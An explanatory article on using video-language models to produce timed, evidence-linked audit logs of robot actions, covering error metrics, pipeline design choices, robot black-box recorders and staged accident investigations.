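# Using video-language models to monitor and audit robots

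## What is a video audit of a robot, and what must its log get right?

A video audit of a robot is a review of recorded footage to establish what the robot did and when. A person can do the review, but researchers now also use video-language models (VLMs), which take video frames and text as input and answer in text. The audit produces an audit log, a timed record of the robot's actions kept so that someone else can check it later.

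Suppose a home robot is clearing a table when its forearm catches a drinking glass, which falls and breaks. A kitchen camera films it at 30 frames a second. The next day an auditor would want to find an entry like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 41.2 s to 42.0 s after the recording starts |
| Actor | Home robot, right arm |
| Action | Forearm strikes glass while reaching for a plate |
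| Object | Drinking glass near the table's edge |
| Outcome | Glass falls to the floor and breaks |
| Evidence | Kitchen camera, frames 1,236 to 1,260 |
| Confidence | 0.85 |

The evidence field lets a second person find the relevant frames and challenge the entry. The confidence figure is the model's estimate of how likely the entry is to be correct, and it helps only if about 85 of every 100 entries marked 0.85 are correct. *VISOR* (2026), a system in which a VLM judges videos of robot tests, attaches an uncertainty estimate of this kind to its verdicts.

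Working systems already produce similar logs. In *RoboLineage* (2026), an open-source tool for managing robot training data, a VLM reviews short windows of frames while the robot works. Each record contains a time, references to the frames, the phase of the task, any risk flags, the visible evidence, a confidence value and a flag for human review. It has no separate field for the actor, which matters little on a lab bench with one known robot but more in a kitchen where family members are also present.

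### Robots, policies and attempts

The robot in the example is an embodied agent, meaning an AI system that acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled robot or a humanoid. Many newer robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns the robot's observations into actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the usual training method, in which human operators steer a robot through tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee and a neural network learns to imitate them. The resulting policies remain sensitive to lighting, the position of objects and the wording of instructions. Their designers often cannot foresee how they will fail, so someone has to watch what the robots do.

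The unit researchers watch is an attempt, which is one recorded try at a task, from instruction to end state. Many papers call it a rollout or an episode.

### Why automate the watching?

Human review is slow. In tests of *RoboLineage* on three robot set-ups doing mostly tabletop work, two trained operators needed 59.2 minutes to review 30 attempts by hand, about two minutes per attempt. That included diagnosing failures and sorting the attempts for training. With the VLM doing the first pass, the operators' time fell to 9.4 minutes, and the model calls cost $11.60. A single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). At two minutes per attempt, a thousand would take about 33 hours to review by hand. Deployed robots would require even more review. A hundred home robots that each record eight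 hours a day would fill the working day of a hundred reviewers watching at normal speed, and nearly all the footage would be uneventful.

The other advantage of a VLM is that it needs only the recording and the instruction. Some failure detectors use a policy's internal signals, which ties them to that policy and its architecture. Navasardyan and colleagues note that a VLM detector can in principle work across policies and robot platforms. A hospital with robots from four manufacturers could run one model over all of them without seeing any manufacturer's software, though it would have to test whether the model is equally accurate on all four.

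### Monitoring, auditing and scoring for training

Three different jobs involve a model watching a robot, and the research literature does not always keep them apart.

Monitoring means judging behaviour while it happens, in time to intervene. Agia defines the task as detecting as early as possible that an attempt will fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what robots need before people can rely on them, calls anomaly detection ineffective if the response comes too late for safe intervention. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested three families of VLMs (Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on video and movement data from three robot navigation case studies. The models had to class each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe before anything went wrong. The best configuration depended on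 whether the user cared most about accurate classes, trustworthy confidence values or early warning.

Auditing happens afterwards, so the auditor can rewind, slow the footage down and use what came later to interpret what came earlier. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which is about software agents that send emails and query databases, defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against rules and assigning responsibility. The paper distinguishes this process from auditability, which means that a system produces and preserves enough evidence for an audit to work. It also distinguishes auditing from its goal, accountability, which means that someone can determine whether the system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. A VLM's log of the broken glass would add to the evidence, but it wouldn't be enough to decide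 who pays for the glass.

Most of the available evidence on VLMs comes from scoring attempts for training, where engineers want to know which ones succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues write that the verdict can serve as a reward when a policy learns by trial and error, as a filter on training data, as a way of ranking policies or as the trigger for a retry. The verdict is usually a yes or a no, which is too little information for an auditor. The robot in the kitchen cleared the table, so its attempt counts as a success regardless of what happened to the glass. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls such cases "unsafe successes" and lists them among the things a deployed robot's records should capture.

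Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, also object to yes-or-no scoring, because it groups attempts that almost succeeded with those that failed at the start, and it hides unsafe contact. They take models originally built to supply training rewards and use them to estimate, moment by moment, how far the robot has progressed towards its goal, which they call auditing. These estimates are much more informative than a single verdict, but they still measure progress on the task, so they can miss damage that doesn't set it back, such as a glass broken while clearing a table.

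A single error also matters more in an audit than in judging success. A training set of thousands of attempts is probably still usable with some wrong labels, but one missing entry can ruin an audit. Poor results on success-judging are therefore stronger evidence about a model's audit logs than good results are. A model that cannot judge whether the plate reached the sink is unlikely to detect a brush of the forearm reliably, but one that can may still miss the glass.

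### Five requirements

An audit log must record only events that happened, include every event that matters, give the correct times, attribute each act to the right agent, and remain unaltered. A different kind of error violates each requirement.

A hallucinated event violates the first of the five conditions. For example, the log records the robot sweeping up the glass, but the footage doesn't show it. The conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a defensible audit overlap heavily with these five but do not focus on this error, presumably because software that logs its own actions rarely records one that didn't happen, whereas a model that describes video can. Evidence frames are the natural defence. *ARC* (2026), a method for training robot models, includes a prompt for a timed narration of a robot video, together with timestamped frames of moments such as first contact and release,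 enough for a reader to reconstruct the main manipulation. *ARC* uses this to produce training data, but an auditor needs much the same thing.

Missed events are harder to catch because there is no entry to check. An empty log may mean that nothing happened, that the model overlooked an event, or that a cupboard door blocked the camera. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes a tool that looks for visible failures in AI-generated robot videos. It warns that an empty report means only that the tool found no sufficiently supported evidence of failure, and that nobody should use the report as a safety certificate. A careful log would therefore also record which footage the model examined and what the camera could not see.

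Which events matter depends on the audit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for logging near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and human corrections, as well as accidents. The choice of fields also matters. Nian and colleagues prove that, for rules a machine can check, if the record omits a field that a rule requires, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, a log without distances cannot show whether a robot followed the rule "stay half a metre away from children".

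Even small timing errors matter because they can change the apparent order of events, and blame often depends on that order. If a child nudged the glass a second before the robot's arm arrived, the robot may not be to blame. Clock times also let an investigator match the video log to the robot's own records.

A video log must correctly identify who or what caused an event, such as whether the robot's arm or a child's elbow hit a glass. Footage can show this, but it seldom shows whether a policy, a fixed script or a remote operator was controlling the robot's arm. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reported that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". A perfect video log of that kick would give the time, the foot and the child, but it would not help anyone assess the engineers' statement. *Towards Trustworthy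 Embodied Intelligence* therefore asks operators to record who or what controlled the robot and when that changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a fuller activity log, which covers all of an agent's inputs and outputs, component by component. Such data lets an investigator distinguish a command the agent issued from an outcome it completed, as does the event record in *HODAgent* (2026), a test system for simulated humanoids.

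Tampering breaks the last requirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tamper-evidence in auditability, and Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and linked to the next entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain after it. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. Even a signed entry can be a hallucination, and only the original footage can expose it, so the footage needs the same protection as the text. *RoboLineage* treats the raw recordings as the source of truth, even though their size makes it tempting to skimp on protecting them. Its structured records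 took up only 0.09% as much space.

### Measuring the errors

Most published scores come from a simple count. Suppose a model judges 100 attempts, of which 20 failed, and its task is to report the failures:

| | Attempt failed (20) | Attempt succeeded (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports failure | 14 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) |
| Model reports success | 6 false negatives (FN) | 72 true negatives (TN) |

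Precision is the share of reported failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the model reported. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that the model reported as failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 14 / 22 = 0.64
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 14 / 20 = 0.70
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 8 / 80 = 0.10
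- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] = ½ × (0.70 + 0.90) = 0.80

Plain accuracy would be 86 out of 100, which is misleadingly high because a model that always answered "success" would get 80. That model's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. In practice, two of the specialised detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested answered "failure" almost regardless of the footage, and one of them got a perfect score on a set that contained only failures. The best of their thirteen models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on attempts made mostly by tabletop robot arms.

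Precision also depends on how common failures are. In that benchmark, 54% of attempts failed. If the model from the table, with its recall of 0.70 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, reviewed 10,000 attempts of which only 100 failed, it would catch 70 failures and raise 990 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 0.64 to about 0.07, even though its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed. The auditor would have to check about fourteen false reports for each true one.

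For monitors, Agia adds detection time, the moment of the earliest warning. A warning at any point in a failed attempt counts as a true positive. That suits someone who wants to stop the robot, but an auditor needs the log to record the right event at the right time.

Hallucinated events lower an event log's precision, and missed events lower its recall. False-alarm rate and balanced accuracy also require a count of true negatives, which here are events that did not happen and that the log correctly left out. These can't be counted unless someone first cuts the footage into clips and asks about each one separately.

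Times have their own measure, temporal IoU (intersection over union), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

- Temporal IoU = length of the overlap between the predicted and true spans / length of the two spans' union

The glass fell between 41.2 and 42.0 seconds. If the log places the event 0.4 seconds late, the overlap is 0.4 seconds, the union is 1.2 seconds and the IoU is 0.33. The same delay on ten seconds of wiping the table gives an IoU of 9.6 / 10.4, or 0.92. Short events such as collisions are therefore the hardest to score well on. IoU also affects precision and recall, because evaluators often count a logged event as correct only if its IoU with a real one passes a threshold such as 0.5. Under that rule, an entry that described the broken glass perfectly but timed it 0.4 seconds late would count as two errors, a hallucinated event and a missed one.

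## How does a model turn robot footage into a timed log?

A VLM rarely receives every frame of a recording. A program first selects some frames, converts them into a form the model can process, adds timestamps and, for longer recordings, splits the sequence into short windows. The model describes each window, and the program merges the descriptions into one log and stores each entry with references to its frames. An error at any step carries over into the next.

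In the broken glass example, the kitchen footage from 30.0 to 50.0 seconds shows the robot's right arm putting a bowl on a tray. The arm then knocks the glass off the table while reaching back across it for a plate, and carries the plate out of view. The clip is fictional, but most of the settings below come from real designs.

### REFLECT, an early design

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), an early system, wrote its log by summarising a robot's sensor data in three layers, without showing any images to a language model. It then asked GPT-4 to explain from the text why the robot had failed.

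The bottom layer turns each camera frame into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their states and relations such as "inside" or "on top of". It also labels sounds. The middle layer keeps only frames where the scene graph has changed, a sound starts or stops, or the robot has just finished a subgoal. Each of these key frames becomes a text entry with a time, the robot's action, the visible objects and any sound. The top layer holds only what the sensors registered at the end of each subgoal. GPT-4 checks the subgoals one by one. If the robot missed one, GPT-4 receives the middle layer's entries up to that moment and explains what went wrong. In one example, the robot tries to put a pot on a stove burner at 00:44, but its gripper is empty. The explanation traces this to 00:36, when the robot dropped the pot.

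Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated household failures and 30 failures of a real robot arm. In simulation, human judges accepted 88.4% of its explanations for execution failures, and 96.0% of the timestamps it gave fell within the correct range. However, the simulator supplied perfect object detection. REFLECT did slightly worse with the real arm, where removing sound cut both figures by around 20%, since a falling object is often easier to hear than to see. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system that narrates selected key events. It compared that system with REFLECT, but had to run REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone.

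An auditor would have reservations about this design. The log is not independent of the robot, because the action in each entry comes from the plan the robot was following. And the scene graph covers only objects that matter to the task and objects near them, so it would probably include a glass beside the plate but not a toddler in the doorway.

### Choosing the camera and the frames

A VLM can work from images alone, which makes the log more independent but leaves out whatever the camera misses. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) used footage from a robot's head camera and left out footage from its wrist camera, which showed too little of the scene. Even in the head camera's footage, the gripper covered part of a cup while holding it, and the VLM was uncertain about the robot's state for most of that time.

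In the kitchen, the robot's head camera might show the plate but not the robot's own forearm. A wall camera would show the whole robot, but the robot's back could hide the table. The model can miss events that the camera doesn't show. It can also log a contact that never happened, because in a flat image an arm that passes in front of a glass can seem to touch it. A second camera helps only if the system can reconcile the two views, which *RoboGaze* describes as still hard for current VLMs.

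The next choice is how many frames to keep. Google's *Video understanding*, the documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second. At that rate, the kitchen clip would include frames at 41.0 and 42.0 seconds. The first shows the glass on the table and the second shows it in pieces on the floor, but neither shows the robot hitting it. The model might still guess correctly that the robot broke the glass, but the log would record a guess as an observation. The illustration therefore uses five frames per second, for a total of 100 frames.

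Some newer Gemini models can choose which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate, which Google calls agentic video understanding. Google claims that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens (the units a model processes) and improves quality by about 7% on long videos. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports the 88% reduction on one long-video test, where usage fell from 397,600 tokens per query to 47,700 and accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%.

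That is a good result for answering a question, since most of a long video is irrelevant to any one question. But a log has to cover the whole video, and a model that skips a quiet stretch may miss an accident. The service returns a trace of its loading steps, but in Google's example each step has an identifier and no start or end time, so an auditor couldn't tell from it which seconds the model never loaded. Google recommends the fixed rate when a user needs "frame-level precision across the entire clip", as an auditor does.

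### Turning frames and times into tokens

In text, a token is a word or part of a word. A VLM also converts each frame into tokens, and their number limits how much footage fits into one request. *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's 2025 documentation, which gave a figure of 258 tokens per frame. With sound and timestamps, video took about 300 tokens per second, so a model that accepted a million tokens could take slightly less than an hour of it. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for at least one model. The 100 kitchen frames would take 25,800 tokens at the higher figure and 7,000 at the lower. Using fewer tokens per frame lets a longer recording fit into one request, but it preserves less detail. The typical error is to misidentify or miss an object, such as a glass at the far end of a table, which fills very little of the image.

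The model also needs the time of each frame. A program can insert the time as text between frames, as Google's service did once per second, or print it in a corner of each image, where the model has to read it correctly. With one timestamp per second and answers in minutes and seconds, the best possible entry for the glass is "00:41 to 00:42", although the accident lasted 0.8 seconds and began after 00:41.

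Mitrevski and colleagues avoid this problem by captioning one frame at a time, so their program can get each caption's time from the frame's position in the recording. But a single frame doesn't show movement. One of their captions describes a robot in front of a cup as "possibly preparing to pick it up", which is a guess about what comes next.

Either way, if the recording's timing is wrong, the log's times will be wrong too. In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts robot video and controls robots. One of their data sources was RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated recordings. Its files state a rate of 30 frames per second, but the true rate is 16.67. A program that used the stated rate would log an event 18 seconds into a recording as happening at 10 seconds.

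### Cutting the footage into windows

Long recordings need windows because the number of frames per request is limited. *RoboGaze* uses windows of four seconds with 16 frames each. Its developers tried other lengths with Gemma4-31B, a VLM with downloadable weights, on 914 AI-generated robot clips. They scored the reports with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100:

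| Window | Frames per window | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8 | 55.8 |
| 4 s | 16 | 57.3 |
| 8 s | 16 | 54.8 |
| 8 s | 32 | 57.0 |

Two-second windows probably did worse because they cut more events in half. Eight-second windows did worse only when the frames were further apart. The differences are small, so window length seems to matter less than keeping enough frames.

These windows don't overlap, so an event that crosses a boundary is split between two of them. In the kitchen, a boundary at 42.0 seconds would put the strike and the fall in one window and the broken glass in the next. Overlapping windows reduce this risk. If a four-second window starts every two seconds, the clip yields nine windows, and the one from 40 to 44 seconds contains the whole accident, but the model processes most frames twice and describes many events more than once.

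Short windows also give the model less context. It may call the same object a glass in one window and a cup in the next, or fail to recognise which subtask the robot is doing. *RoboGaze* therefore starts by summarising the task and the opening scene, and supplies both summaries with every window. Without the summaries, F1 fell from 57.3 to 50.5.

### Asking for fields

A model asked to describe a window of footage will produce a paragraph, which is hard to search or check, so most designs have the model fill in separate fields. Sidorov and colleagues built an unusually strict version to caption about 1.4 million clips of two-armed robots, each at most ten seconds long. They wanted the captions for training, but many of their precautions also apply to audit logs.

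The VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, fills in nine fields in a single dialogue, one per turn, so each answer can build on the earlier ones. The first five cover the robot, the background, the lighting, the look of the image and the general activity. The last four are an attempt record, a list of timed action phases, a paragraph narrating the whole video and a consistency check.

The model must fill in the attempt record before the phases because it receives a label with the robot's goal, such as grasping bread and placing it on a plate, and could easily describe that goal instead of the footage. In the attempt record, it uses the final frame to state whether the object moved, where the robot's hand ended up and how far the attempt got. The later fields must agree with this record. In the bread example, the robot reaches and grasps from 0:00 to 0:04, carries the bread to the plate until 0:07, and lets go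 and withdraws until 0:10.

The instructions also forbid the model from describing details of contact that are not clearly visible in the footage. A program checks each answer for forbidden phrases, the wrong name for the robot's hand, and claims of contact or completion that contradict the attempt record. If it finds one, it sends the phrase back and the model rewrites the field, at most twice. If the problem remains, the whole dialogue starts again, up to four attempts in total. This process produced accepted captions for 1.24 million clips and left 187,000 without one.

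An audit log should copy the rule on contact but state when contact was unclear, because whether the arm touched the glass may be the whole dispute. Other rules would harm an audit. Sidorov and colleagues ban hedging, but an auditor needs to know when the model was unsure. They also reject captions whose motion doesn't match the goal in the label. That is sensible for training data, but an auditor is looking for robots that did something other than their task. The 187,000 clips without a caption, about 13% of the total, drop out of the training that needs text. In an audit, a person would have to review them.

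The timed phases also don't suit accidents well, because there can be at most five and they must follow one another without gaps or overlaps. The kitchen robot breaks the glass while still reaching for the plate, so the log needs two entries for the same moment. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for the same fields as the earlier sample entry, allows events to overlap, and tells the model to write "not visible" where the frames don't make the answer clear.

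### Merging, verifying and storing

Three of the nine kitchen windows contain part of the accident, and the model returns an entry for each:

| Window | Entry | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 38–42 s | Forearm strikes glass; outcome not visible | 41.2–41.8 s |
| 40–44 s | Forearm strikes glass; glass falls and breaks | 41.2–42.0 s |
| 42–46 s | Glass breaks on floor; cause not visible | 42.0–42.2 s |

The program now has to treat these entries as one event. *RoboGaze* uses a temporal IoU threshold of 0.6 for merging. The first two entries overlap for 0.6 seconds out of a combined 0.8, an IoU of 0.75, so they would be merged. The third doesn't overlap with either, so it would stay separate and the log would report two broken glasses. A looser threshold could instead merge two glasses that fell a moment apart. It is safer to show the model the footage from 40 to 46 seconds again, together with the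 competing entries, and ask whether they describe the same glass.

*RoboGaze* includes a second look of this kind and reports that it was the most valuable part of the system. After the first stage gathers context, a router selects up to three of six failure categories for each subtask. The VLM then receives a separate prompt for each selected category and proposes candidate failures, each with a type, time span, evidence, severity and confidence. Finally, the same VLM, now instructed to act as a critic, re-examines every candidate and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another. It should reject a candidate if normal behaviour explains the images better, for example if an object that seems to have vanished is only hidden.

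With Gemma4-31B, 86% of the clips without failures correctly received an empty report, compared with only 21% when the critic was removed. Removing the critic also raised the share of severe failures found from 91% to 94%, so the critic must have been rejecting some real ones. An audit log should therefore keep rejected candidates in a separate list, where a person can review them after an accident.

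The full system reached an average F1 of 57.3 across eight VLMs from spring 2026, compared with 23.5 for a single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Experienced human annotators reached 74.6 when compared with one another on 180 of the clips. These results are good evidence that checking candidates helps. They don't show how well the system would log a real robot, because the clips are generated video, where a hand can pass through a cup or an object can appear from nowhere.

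The last step is to store the events. The benchmark behind *RoboGaze* records each event in both seconds and frame numbers. In one clip, a gripper closes through the rim of a glass from 31.1 to 34.1 seconds, or frames 498 to 546, and the evidence field lists frames 502 to 538. If the frame rate turns out to be wrong, as in RoboTwin's files, anyone can use the frame numbers to recalculate the times. A common mistake would be to store a frame's position in its window instead of its position in the recording. In the kitchen clip, the strike begins at the seventh sampled frame of the window that starts at 40 seconds, which is frame 1,236 of the recording. The stored times and frame numbers are useful only while the original video exists.

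The finished log for the illustration looks like this. The actor in every row is the home robot's right arm.

| Time (s) | Action | Outcome | Evidence frames | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0–36.4 | Puts bowl on tray | Bowl rests on tray | 900–1,092 | 0.95 |
| 36.4–43.0 | Reaches across table for plate | Hand arrives at plate | 1,092–1,290 | 0.94 |
| 41.2–42.0 | Forearm strikes glass | Glass falls to the floor and breaks | 1,236–1,260 | 0.85 |
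| 43.0–48.6 | Grasps plate and carries it away | Plate leaves the table | 1,290–1,458 | 0.92 |
| 48.6–50.0 | Not visible: arm outside the camera's view | Unknown | 1,458–1,500 | None |

### Free description or a fixed list?

The model in the illustration could describe any event in its own words. The alternative is to give it a fixed list of questions or event types, such as "Did the robot drop an object?" A fixed list is easier to score because a program can compare the answers with a human annotator's. Free descriptions can include events that nobody thought to ask about, but someone then has to decide whether "the arm knocks over a tumbler" and "the robot breaks a glass" mean the same thing.

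Automatic scoring of free text can be unreliable. Mitrevski and colleagues asked language models to summarise what should happen during simple tasks, such as placing a cup, and measured how similar the summaries were to reference texts, with 1 being a perfect match. Models given only the name of the task and no footage still scored between 0.76 and 0.92. When Claude Opus 4.6 received captions of real attempts at placing a cup, its score for the plain-language summary fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because it correctly wrote "counter" where the reference text had "placing surface". A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a log reflects the footage.

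Fixed lists of failure types have gaps. *RoboGaze* uses 30 types, each with a definition and a rule for telling it apart from similar ones. In a test of the list, annotators who had never seen it described the failures in 40 clips in their own words. Of 96 failures, 81 matched exactly one type, 11 needed two or more and 4 matched none. Annotators who did use the list also marked events that fitted no type. After review, 12 of these remained unclassified, and four of the 12 concerned the behaviour of someone or something in the background. In a home, such an event could be a child nudging a glass.

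Even with a fixed list of types, two senior annotators who had marked the same event agreed on its broad category 84% of the time and on its exact type only 60% of the time. An auditor who wants comparable counts should therefore probably count the broad categories.

An auditor can also combine the two approaches in one prompt, with the fixed questions first and then a request for anything else that changed in the scene. The auditor can measure the answers to the fixed questions, and a person can review the rest. The order of the questions may matter, since a model that has just answered ten questions about dropped objects may be more likely to report a dropped object.

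### Comparing a log with normal behaviour

To show which logged events were unusual, Mitrevski and colleagues build a graph of expected states from footage of successful attempts. A VLM captions each step in which the arm moves, using a vocabulary of 16 relations such as "above", "holding" and "pushing". A language model summarizes each attempt from its captions, combines the summaries into one description of the skill and converts that description into the graph. The graph lists which states may follow each state. For picking up a cup, the states include approaching the cup, being in front of it and holding it.

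When the robot tries the task again, a VLM labels the latest few frames with the current state or "uncertain". The system raises an alarm if the robot moves between two states that the graph doesn't connect, or if the label changes to "uncertain".

The evidence that this works as a monitor is limited to a few examples. In one, a robot picked up a cup and dropped it, and after a short delay the VLM correctly reported that the robot was back in front of the cup. But the system would have raised frequent false alarms, partly because the graph lacked a harmless transition. A person could read the graph and add the missing transition, which is an advantage over a neural network that outputs only a score. In another example, someone covered the camera, and the VLM's output correctly became uncertain. Earlier in the same attempt, the VLM had reported that the cup was already in place, probably because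 a different cup was on the counter. The graph for the cup also worked for a different robot picking up an apple, after the program swapped the object's name.

An auditor could use such a graph to find the moments in a long log that deserve a closer look. But a robot that finds a new and equally acceptable way to do the task may trigger a false alarm, because the graph contains only what happened in the recorded successes. The graph would probably also miss the broken glass, as a success verdict would, because none of the 16 relations describes hitting, dropping or breaking.

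## What do robots already record, and how are their accidents investigated?

A robot's controller, the computer that drives its motors, usually keeps its own log. The log typically records each joint's position, motor commands, force or current readings, fault codes and software versions. These direct measurements describe the robot's body much more precisely than a description of video could.

These logs contain much less about everything else. In the kitchen example, the controller's log would show the path of the forearm and perhaps a small jump in motor current at 41.2 seconds. It wouldn't show what the arm hit, and a drinking glass is so light that the jump might be lost in normal variation. It also wouldn't show whether a child was standing at the table, unless the robot had detected the child and saved the result.

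Where people are standing matters in many accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. In most of the robot accidents, the robot struck a worker inside its working area with a move the worker did not expect. Only about 20% of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic operation. A joint log can show that the robot moved as commanded, but not where the worker stood or why.

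### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought deploying a robot without one would be unethical. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for these recorders in social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people.

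The recorder takes data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it can't affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others hold operating data, which can include:

- the position the controller demanded from each motor and the position the motor reached
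- readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors
- battery level and Wi-Fi status
- commands from users and the robot's replies
- the robot's decisions, with a reason such as "obstacle detected"
- sound clips and still images from the robot's cameras.

Every record includes a date, a time in milliseconds and a checksum (a short code computed from the record's contents). Operating records also include the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one.

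Nearly all the operating fields are optional, including images and sound, so a robot could meet the draft standard without recording anything outside its own body. The draft's suggested default sampling rates are also low for accidents, at one motor reading every two seconds and one camera image every ten seconds or less often. At those rates, a recorder would have a 40% chance of taking a motor reading during the 0.8 seconds of the glass accident and at most an 8% chance of capturing an image. Manufacturers can sample faster, and they would have to if the recorder were meant for accidents.

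The checksum protects against accidental damage but not against tampering. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic hash, so anyone who can edit a record can also compute a matching checksum. Without further protection, such a recorder would be at level 0 on the scale of Nian and colleagues. A checksum also can't detect a record that was wrong from the start. In the draft's own example, a command to run has the same timestamp as a command to halt eight records earlier. That timestamp is about 11 seconds earlier than the one on the record just before the run command. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real log it would confuse the order of events.

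Aircraft recorders are far more developed. They date from 1958, and on modern aircraft they store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. According to the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, they typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The draft standard for robots sets no minimum duration, which matters because some accidents aren't noticed right away. If a family found the broken glass in the evening, a recorder with an hour of storage would already have overwritten the data from that morning.

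### Staged accidents

In the British project RoboTIPS, Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. Other volunteers played the victim, witnesses and managers. Only the victim knew the whole story in advance. The investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved, and had to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

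*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which a man played an elderly resident lying injured on his kitchen floor while a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, wandered around without raising the alarm. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, interviewed the victim, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the home, and examined the recorder's data. They correctly worked out the robot's role, even though the testimony was "not always reliable". RoboTIPS (2025) reports that two other investigators also succeeded when the team staged the full version in July 2022. In June 2023, the project ran an investigation into a robotic toy dog whose behaviour had changed and distressed a girl, without staging the harm itself. The scenario included a software virus, and the investigators used testimony and recorder data to find the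 cause of the misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of a staged accident. A volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker, and wore a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms lift loads. In the story, Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face and knocks him out.

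The recorder saved 12 values every second. Six covered the muscle sensors and the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the other six covered the elbows' position, torque and temperature. On the day, a fault stopped the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors. The two investigators interviewed six people, including a representative of the manufacturer, before they looked at the data.

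Mike said Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul, but the investigators couldn't be confident without the muscle data. The position data also covered only the elbows, so a shove with the shoulder might not have been recorded. A camera with a clear view would probably have shown whether Paul pushed him.

The investigators were highly confident in their explanation of the second accident. All the values had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting a box. It had lost power, because the organisers had cut it on purpose, but for safety they had done so when Paul was not moving a box. The elbow position and torque readings from just before the cut might have revealed this, although one reading a second gives only a rough picture of a lift. The zeros could also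 have meant that the recorder had failed, so after the debriefing the team recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

The investigators later thought they should have read the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a data log is persuasive but covers only part of what happened. They found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay the recording. A readable, timed description of video might help in a similar way, but it would be just as persuasive when wrong.

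These exercises don't show how much the recorder helped, because nobody investigated the same accidents without it. The team that developed the recorder also wrote the scenarios, and in the exoskeleton case it built the cause into the data. Data from a real accident is unlikely to reveal the cause so easily.

### Why testimony is not enough

Witnesses can describe a whole room, but they forget things quickly. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) interviewed 22 people online, using drawings of an elderly woman who had fallen near her robot. Each participant played a neighbour who finds her, and moments later answered questions about the scene. Several did not remember that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when the interviewer asked about it. People might pay more attention at a real accident than during a video call, but they would also be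 more frightened and would usually wait longer to be interviewed.

Witnesses also tend to explain what robots do as if the robots were people. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators expected to hear robots described as shy or as behaving oddly. An investigator would have to work out what the robot physically did from a statement like "the robot did not want me to".

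Winfield and colleagues' 2020 framework recommends checking any causal claim in testimony against physical evidence where possible. Investigators then use why-because analysis, which links events into a graph of causes. For each link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

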